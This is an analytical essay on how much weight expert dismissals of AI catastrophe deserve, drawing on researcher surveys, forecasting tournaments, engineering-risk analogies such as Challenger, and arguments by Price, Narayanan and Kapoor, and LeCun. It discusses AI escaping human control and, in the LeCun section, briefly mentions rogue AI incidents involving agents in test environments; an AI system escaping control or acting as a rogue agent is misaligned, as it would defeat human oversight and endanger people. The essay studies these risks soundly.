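A bad sample can distort the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people attending a debate at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Before the debate, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the AI researchers' median.

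O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3.4 per cent as a corrective to the focus on extinction. It is good evidence that most researchers worry more about other things, such as malicious use (10.6 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent), but it doesn't measure how many dismiss catastrophe. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance and misinformation is certain may name misinformation. A further 4.0 per cent named the problem of keeping AI under human control, and losing that control is the usual explanation of how extinction might happen. Only 1.4 per cent said that nothing worried them. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people invited.

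All these answers are at least two years old, and opinion may have shifted. In 2023, 35 per cent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so this is only a rough sign of growing concern.

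### The builders

In the nuclear and space programmes, the people responsible for a machine usually gave the lowest estimates of its risk, whereas many of the people who build advanced AI give high estimates.

| Person | Role | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of neural networks | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% |
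| Neel Nanda | Researcher at Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Researcher at OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The figures don't all refer to the same event. Amodei's is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nanda's is for extinction, and he called it "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The last two come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), which notes that Irving gave no time limit. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number in September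 2026, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

A list of individuals can't show how common a view is, because journalists quote people who say striking things. But 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. It warns of a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it once companies automate AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) explains the mechanism as a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The signatories want governments to develop ways to slow this down if necessary, but they don't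 say how likely a catastrophe is.

Jordan attributes the alarm mostly to naive people in their twenties who don't do engineering work. That describes some of the people involved, but not the chief scientists who signed. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was.

People's motives in this debate are hard to judge. Jordan thinks AI companies use warnings of catastrophe to attract attention and excuse themselves from criticism. LeCun thinks the warnings hurt the industry, and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He now runs his own AI company, so he has commercial interests too. People who were already worried about AI may also have chosen to work at the companies that issue the warnings, in which case their concern partly predates anything they learned there. Still, dismissal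 is clearly only one of several professional views, and it isn't the usual view among the best-known builders of AI.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has also put these questions to smaller groups and given them more time. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that helped other people improve theirs. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90 per cent running from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero.

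The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of this range to work through their disagreement. Both sides included intelligent people and had time to hear the other's arguments. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent. The concerned experts put it at 20 per cent, more than 160 times as high.

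In May and June 2026, the institute asked a larger panel about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity. Experts answered for two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
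|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the slow scenario, the median expert gave a 1 in 50 chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The superforecasters on the panel took the risk of smaller disasters seriously. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent.

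### Forecasts that were too low

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI performance. Three used standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these outcomes.

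| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all four scores at once. If they were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. If instead an olympiad gold guaranteed the three test results, the chance of all four would be the chance of the gold, which was 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts, and the ratio would be less than 4. The results therefore favour the experts on AI progress, but perhaps only modestly, and both groups expected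 much slower progress than occurred.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster change in general.

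In 2025, the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert's estimate as 60 per cent by 2040, and Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives it as 20 per cent by 2030. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A 20 per cent chance by 2030 is only about 4 per cent a year if spread evenly over the five years, so the panel had again been too cautious, though one event is weak evidence of poor calibration.

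Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. These forecasters were unusually worried, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Predicting test scores one year ahead is easier than three years ahead, so their success doesn't prove that worried people forecast better.

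### Forecasts that were too high

People have also expected AI to take over whole jobs much sooner than it has. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it didn't open even a small robotaxi service until 2025. Both men now give substantial probabilities of AI catastrophe, so some people who warn about AI catastrophe have made bad forecasts too.

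Researchers as a group seem to have made similar mistakes. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from 2016 with those from 2022 and 2023 for 18 tasks, and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Researchers also pushed back the dates by which they expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. These revisions don't confirm that the earlier forecasts were wrong, but people usually push a date back because progress has been slower than they expected.

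Forecasts have kept moving in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks well-known forecasters and finds that nearly all who changed their AGI dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the nine months to spring 2026, the institute's panel also raised its expectations of AI's impact.

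These errors may follow a pattern. Forecasters underestimated AI on problems with clear answers, such as olympiad questions, and overestimated it on jobs like driving, where unusual situations arise and mistakes have serious consequences. If causing a catastrophe is more like doing such a job, sceptics can take some comfort from the slow arrival of driverless cars. If AI could become dangerous by automating its own research, progress in mathematics and programming matters more, and those are the two fields LeCun exempts from his criticism of current AI.

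### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve may still be right about the danger. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster has to judge both how capable AI will become and what would happen as a result. The olympiad result tested only the first judgement.

The 2026 panel's figures give an idea of how much the first judgement matters. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, with a 2 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance should put the overall risk at

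0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

If the forecaster then raises the chance of rapid progress to 50 per cent, the risk becomes

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

So even a large mistake about progress only roughly doubles the risk. With the same fivefold difference, a superforecaster in the tournament who put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent because they were certain of slow progress would raise it to 1.9 per cent if they became certain of rapid progress, which is still below the AI experts' 3 per cent. Most of the disagreement between the two groups must therefore have another source, unless superforecasters think rapid progress is much more than five times as dangerous as slow progress.

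The institute likewise found almost no correlation in the tournament between how accurate people were on the questions with known answers and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. With so few questions about AI, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, but so far nobody can use forecasting skill to decide which side to believe.

The forecasting record matters most for people who dismiss catastrophe because they think AI will not become capable enough. It is much weaker evidence about LeCun's belief that engineers can make a capable system safe, and it is not evidence about whether present harms deserve more attention.

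Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe won't settle the matter either, because the panel's figures imply at least a 99 per cent chance of that outcome whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

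## How much weight does a confident dismissal of AI catastrophe deserve?

When an expert says that AI won't cause a catastrophe, the strength of that evidence depends on the expert's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they would be to dismiss the danger if it were negligible than if it were real. An expert who would be equally likely to dismiss it in both cases has a ratio of 1, so their dismissal is no evidence.

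Some dismissals make no claim about probability. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) finds it hard to tell whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think the chance is negligible, or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Only a claim that the chance is negligible can count as evidence about the risk.

### Two experts and a 5 per cent risk

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is heading for a catastrophe, and that the danger is otherwise negligible. The observer then asks one of two hypothetical experts, who either dismisses the danger or warns about it.

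| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissing a negligible danger | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of dismissing a real danger | 9% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a dismissal | 10 | 1.5 |
| Observer's estimate after a dismissal | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Observer's estimate after a warning | 32% | 7.3% |

The observer gets the fourth row by dividing the starting odds of 5 to 95 by the ratio. Expert A's dismissal turns them into 5 to 950, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The last row shows that anyone who would be greatly reassured by Expert A must also be ready to be greatly alarmed by them.

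Neither dismissal lowers the estimate to anywhere near one in a million. That would take a likelihood ratio of about 53,000, so even an expert who always dismissed negligible dangers could dismiss a real one no more than once in 53,000 times.

Nobody can measure these ratios for AI experts, because nobody yet knows which of them are right, but older cases suggest what makes a ratio high or low. The four companies that supplied American reactors all argued that a failed emergency shutdown was not a credible event. They had strong commercial reasons to say so whether or not it was true, so their ratio was probably close to 1. The physicists who concluded that the atmosphere would not catch fire compared the energy gained with the energy lost, using assumptions that favoured a fire. If the air could have burned, that comparison would probably have shown it, so their dismissal deserved much more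 weight.

Agreement between experts adds weight only if they reached their views separately. Ten independent dismissals with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58 and lower the estimate from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Ten experts repeating one argument would lower it hardly more than one expert would. The observer also has to count the warnings. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun dismisses the danger, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about it. If all three were like Expert B and independent, their combined opinions would raise the estimate from 5 per cent to 7.3 per cent.

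The same opinions are also easy to count twice. The 5 per cent in this example matches the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which already reflects the answers of the sceptics who took part. Someone who starts from that median should lower it in response to a particular expert's dismissal only if that expert knows something that most of the field does not.

### An expert who says one in a million

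Some experts give a number, or say "zero". The flawed-argument formula adds the risk that remains if the expert's reasoning is wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously flawed, and an observer who discovered the flaw would go back to 5 per cent:

0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The corrected risk is 0.5 per cent, the same as after Expert A's dismissal. Almost all of it comes from the second term.

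| Chance of a serious flaw | Corrected risk, if the observer goes back to 5% | Corrected risk, if the observer goes back to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.001% |

Even the smallest figure in the table is ten times the expert's, and it assumes an argument with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Johnson thought the chance of such a flaw might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 for safety assessments in particle physics, where the theory is far better tested than any theory of how advanced AI will behave. The same reasoning applies to a claim that catastrophe is impossible, which, as Ord and colleagues put it, means only that the event is impossible if all our current beliefs are correct.

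The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone, but their argument has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed. An observer who would say 5 per cent without the argument should then estimate 52 per cent.

The formula can't settle a dispute between people who would fall back on different probabilities. One commenter on Chappell's essay starts with a probability far below 1 per cent for superintelligence in any given decade, and sees little evidence for raising it because present methods seem to lack abilities that superintelligence would need. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do, and the first general-purpose electronic computer took another century. Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely than average to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress,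 when many experts think it may be close. On this view, Lovelace's contemporaries could still have allowed a 1 per cent chance that progress wouldn't stall.

Chappell seems right about this. The commenter's argument that something essential is missing could be correct, but the question is hard and informed people disagree about it. The argument would have to be more than 99 per cent certain to keep the chance of superintelligence within ten years well below 1 per cent. However, to get the chance of catastrophe, that 1 per cent still has to be multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would turn out disastrously.

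### Price's argument from Challenger

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people who dismiss AI catastrophe often overlook how strong their grounds need to be. Hospital emergency departments already follow this principle when they treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

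Price's main example is Challenger. Six months before the disaster, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's boosters, had warned their managers that the O-rings could cause a catastrophe. When the forecast for the launch was below freezing, the engineers argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

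Price thinks the managers ignored some simple rules for dealing with new risks, which are to listen to the people who know most, to expect them to say unwelcome things, and to remember that others may attack them because their advice is expensive. Price applies these rules to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which called warnings of AI catastrophe "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they distracted people from real problems. The journal had no body of expertise that could have justified such a confident dismissal. Price is also sceptical of overly dismissive AI experts, and asks whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

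Price acknowledges several differences between the two cases. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the machines that most worry people. NASA and Thiokol had procedures for hearing the engineers' advice, though these broke down, and AI has no equivalent institutions. The biggest difference is the number of lives at risk, which was seven on Challenger and might be eight billion with AI.

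Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on the risk of extinction we could safely ignore. The comparison is loose, because passengers accept that risk separately for each flight, and it is unclear what counts as one flight in AI development. But the exact limit hardly matters here, because the lowest estimate quoted for LeCun, below 0.01 per cent, could still be nearly 1,000 times Price's limit. A 0.01 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people means 800,000 deaths on average.

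The Challenger case is less helpful in deciding what to do about AI. Boisjoly's advice was easy to follow, because NASA only had to wait for warmer weather. Halting AI would mean giving up or delaying whatever good it might do, and a company or country that stopped alone might be overtaken. Price's principle is a strong reason to investigate the danger and take precautions that require little sacrifice, but whether to take those that require a lot depends much more on whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 per cent.

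### Objective probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Price argues that the difference between the shuttle engineers' data and the guesswork in estimates of AI risk is one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of shuttles either, and people who manage risks often have to derive rough probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. They can't avoid choosing when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

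Price somewhat understates the difference, because the shuttle's engineers could at least look at the failure record of other solid-fuel rockets, and AI has no comparable record. A government must still decide what to do, and deciding to do nothing relies on a judgement of the risk as much as deciding to act does.

The other objection is called Pascal's mugging, after a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring him a fortune tomorrow. The man thinks the chance that the mugger will pay is one in a trillion, so the mugger promises more than a trillion times what is in the wallet. Going only by average gain, the man should hand it over. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count in the same way, anyone could block any project by describing a bad enough disaster.

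Price calls this a reasonable point but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That answers someone who accepts a figure such as 1 per cent but thinks it too small to matter. Safety rules routinely cover much smaller risks, and they aren't dismissed as a case of Pascal's mugging. For example, American guidelines limit the chance that a ship will bring down a critical bridge to 1 in 10,000 per year.

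A high estimate of the risk from AI doesn't answer someone who thinks the figures are invented, because the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who promises a vast reward in return for your wallet, can also claim a 10 per cent chance of paying. But the AI figures come from many people with relevant knowledge, some of whom have nothing obvious to gain, and they give reasons others can examine. This is much stronger evidence than a stranger's promise, although it is much weaker than a record of actual failures.

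The objection is stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one in a billion chance could seem more important than any present problem. Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk for relying on expected values under deep uncertainty. They find this hard to justify and out of line with good practice in disaster research. They also worry about "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. Price's argument doesn't depend on counting future generations, since eight billion living people are enough to make a 1 per cent risk important.

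### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed case for ignoring estimates of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate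 to large ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anybody might offer, such as that AI would cool the planet to help its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

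A forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record, so forecasters' records may not show whom to trust about such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart by their scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

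The problem is less severe if we look only at the forecasts of 1 per cent. In the example, events that the cautious forecaster puts at 1 per cent happen about half that often. Showing this would take about 3,000 such forecasts, or 300,000 forecasts in all. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone keeps giving 5 per cent to things that almost never happen, about 60 of those forecasts would reveal the mistake. But we would need 60 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and nobody can supply them, so the argument still holds in this case.

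They also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, forecasters receive an unlimited penalty if they give zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of the range. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause.

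Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe citizens an explanation when they restrict what people may do. They say a guess that reasonable people can reject isn't good enough, especially when the restriction falls on particular groups, such as companies that want to publish their models. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas Price puts it on those who dismiss the danger.

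These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Price asks what would justify setting the danger aside, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask what would justify limiting people's freedom. A government could decide that it has too little evidence to stop AI development and also too little to ignore the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

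Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a poor basis for a confident dismissal, since it implies that nobody can justify an estimate of one in a million any more than one of 5 per cent. A reader of their essay made a similar objection to its claim that restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk, which also seems to require knowledge that they say nobody has. They don't discuss possible underestimates, because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. That makes sense when a government is considering a ban, but not when it is deciding whether to do nothing.

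Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), moves further from dismissal. They present AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They warn that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from damage.

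They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to their predictions. Someone can rightly expect AI to stay under control while still allowing a 5 per cent chance that it won't, and planning for that possibility.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had a research programme to test their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt too slowly for it to transform society at the same speed. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. If reviewers accept later papers, they will have evidence against their own view of how AI progresses,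 so their scepticism is more informative than scepticism that no result could change.

### How large the correction can be

The size of engineers' typical errors also gives sceptics some support. The Reactor Safety Study probably underestimated the risk of a core melt by a factor of 4 to 10, which isn't enough to make a negligible risk large. The table applies the errors in three engineering estimates to a claimed probability of one in a million.

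| Estimate | How many times too low | Claim of one in a million, with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, Reactor Safety Study | 4 to 10 | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Overheating 787 battery, Boeing | 120 to 400 | 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 2,500 |
| Loss of a shuttle, NASA management | About 1,500 | 1 in 670 |

Even correcting for an error as large as the shuttle managers' would raise an estimate of one in a million only to 0.15 per cent. Reaching 5 per cent would take a factor of 50,000, so someone who accepts the sceptic's figure as a reasonable starting point can't get to a high risk by pointing out that engineers are overconfident.

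That starting point is hard to accept. A multiplier suits a thorough calculation like the Reactor Safety Study, but not a figure that expresses only how unlikely something feels. The flawed-argument formula suits such a figure better, and it can give 0.5 per cent or more.

Errors by a factor of 4 to 10 also matter more for moderate estimates. If a careful sceptic put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and underestimated it by the same factor as the Reactor Safety Study, the true risk would be between 0.4 and 1 per cent.

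### Where the analogy with engineering breaks down

A reactor's designers know what every part is for, can list the ways it might fail, and can look up how often similar parts have failed. None of this is possible yet for advanced AI, because developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "intellect we don't fully understand".

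Aircraft engineers can rely on earlier models because each new one changes so little, but the design of AI systems keeps changing. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks the best AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, it grows roughly eightfold to sixteenfold in a year, so a judgement based on last year's systems may already be out of date.

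The absence of a catastrophe so far is not much comfort either. Ten years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above about 26 per cent, and even that assumes future systems will be no more dangerous than past ones.

All this makes a tiny estimate very hard to defend, but it also undermines confident predictions of doom. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains of never having seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to destroy humanity to killing everyone. People who predict this also have no failure record to learn from. If their prediction depends on five events, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, its overall probability is only 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. Small errors in many such steps made Apollo's analysts far too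 pessimistic.

Refuting the best-known route to disaster doesn't rule out others, though. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue. Nielsen thinks the more fundamental problem is that very capable AI would make it easier for people to create dangerous technologies. If half of someone's 5 per cent estimate of catastrophe came from rogue AI, a perfect argument against rogue AI would still leave 2.5 per cent. Overlooking the other routes is the same mistake that students and mechanics made with the incomplete fault tree.

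Ignorance about AI weakens the dismissal more than the warning, because doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is tiny. Research and inexpensive precautions remain sensible even if someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent is ten times too high, since 5 per cent is ample reason for them. The case for an immediate worldwide halt depends more on the estimate being right, because a halt would require large sacrifices that a small risk would not justify.

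### Engineers, managers and outsiders

Working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle about 1,000 times higher than NASA's management did. If AI companies were like NASA in 1986, we would expect their technical staff to be worried and their leaders to be reassuring.

Many of the technical staff are worried. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also warned about the danger. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Pachocki, who runs OpenAI's research, thinks no company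 should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed.

NASA's managers said the shuttle was safe and launched it, while the leaders of AI companies say their technology may be dangerous and keep building it. The pressure to continue is similar, though for AI it comes largely from competition with other companies and with China. The closest match to NASA management's confidence may be in government. When asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any". He was worried that the United States might lose its lead of about a year over China. That worry gave him a motive to want the danger to be small, but he gave no reason to think it is.

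Staff warnings should be discounted somewhat too. Boisjoly was judging a part his own company had made, and he had eroded rings from earlier flights as evidence. AI researchers know how their models behave in tests, but predicting extinction also requires judgements about war, politics and how societies respond to threats. Marcus sees less reason to trust them on these subjects. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to computer scientists who dismiss the danger.

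Arguments about motive tend to cancel out. Marcus thinks predictions of doom attract investors and have made the leading companies richer and more powerful, while LeCun thinks they are terrible marketing. They can't both be right about the effect on the industry, and neither claim is evidence of how dangerous AI is. Statements are most credible when the speaker loses something by making them. Coxon gave up a job, which suggests he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

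### What should change the weight of a dismissal

The earlier cases suggest some features to look for.

| Gives a dismissal more weight | Gives it less weight |
|---|---|
| It names an event, a period and a probability | It expresses a lack of worry |
| Others can check the reasoning | It rests on the speaker's reputation |
| It covers several routes to disaster | It refutes the best-known route |
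| It explains what would protect people if the main argument failed | Everything depends on one assumption |
| The speaker says what evidence would change their mind | Every incident confirms what the speaker already thought |
| The speaker would lose by being wrong, or has nothing to gain | The speaker's job or business depends on the answer |

The period that a dismissal covers is especially important. Marcus argues that AI won't kill everyone by 2030, which even most worried experts would accept, but he thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern how fast and how completely AI will transform the world, not whether it is heading in that direction. If these arguments are right, they lower the risk for this decade much more than the risk for the century. Williams also says that none of these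 arguments is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong.

LeCun's October 2026 statement is a good test case because few people who dismiss the danger know more about the technology. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about that year's rogue AI incidents, including the Hugging Face hack.

Several things count in favour of his dismissal. He helped invent the methods behind today's AI and was Meta's chief AI scientist, so he understands the systems he discusses. He also gives reasons others can check, such as the gradual pace of progress and the limits of current systems. He has addressed misuse as well as rogue AI. In Seoul, according to 박, he said developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers.

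His explanation of the incidents is less reassuring than he makes it sound. The incidents may have been preventable, but so was the loss of Challenger. If, as he says, a leading company ran powerful agents in badly designed test environments, that is evidence about how carefully companies will handle more powerful ones. An engineer who found that a reactor's containment was badly designed would normally be concerned. The incidents should have raised his estimate of the risk at least slightly. They apparently didn't, which suggests that he might dismiss a real danger in the same way.

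He also offers little other support for his conclusion if his main argument fails. Gradual progress would give people time to learn from small accidents, but he doesn't explain what would protect them if AI began to improve itself quickly. The developers' adjustments don't fill this gap, because they depend on the same companies whose engineering he criticises.

He also has a commercial interest in dismissing the warnings. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AMI Labs, his company, is building "world models" for industry, a rival to the approach of the companies whose warnings he rejects. He would benefit if customers and governments thought that language models were limited and that AI in general was safe. This is reason to discount his view only modestly, since he could hold it sincerely and the people he criticises have commercial interests of their own. His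 description of Anthropic's chief executive as "deluded" and of worried staff as suffering from "paranoia" deserves no weight in either direction, and Price would class it with the noise that surrounds most unwelcome warnings.

A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair for LeCun's dismissal, though this figure is a judgement. It would lower an estimate of 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Someone who trusted him much more, and used a ratio of 10, would still put the risk at about 1 in 200. His dismissal would deserve a higher ratio if he named a result that would worry him, such as an AI that improved its successors without human help, and explained what would keep people safe if it happened.
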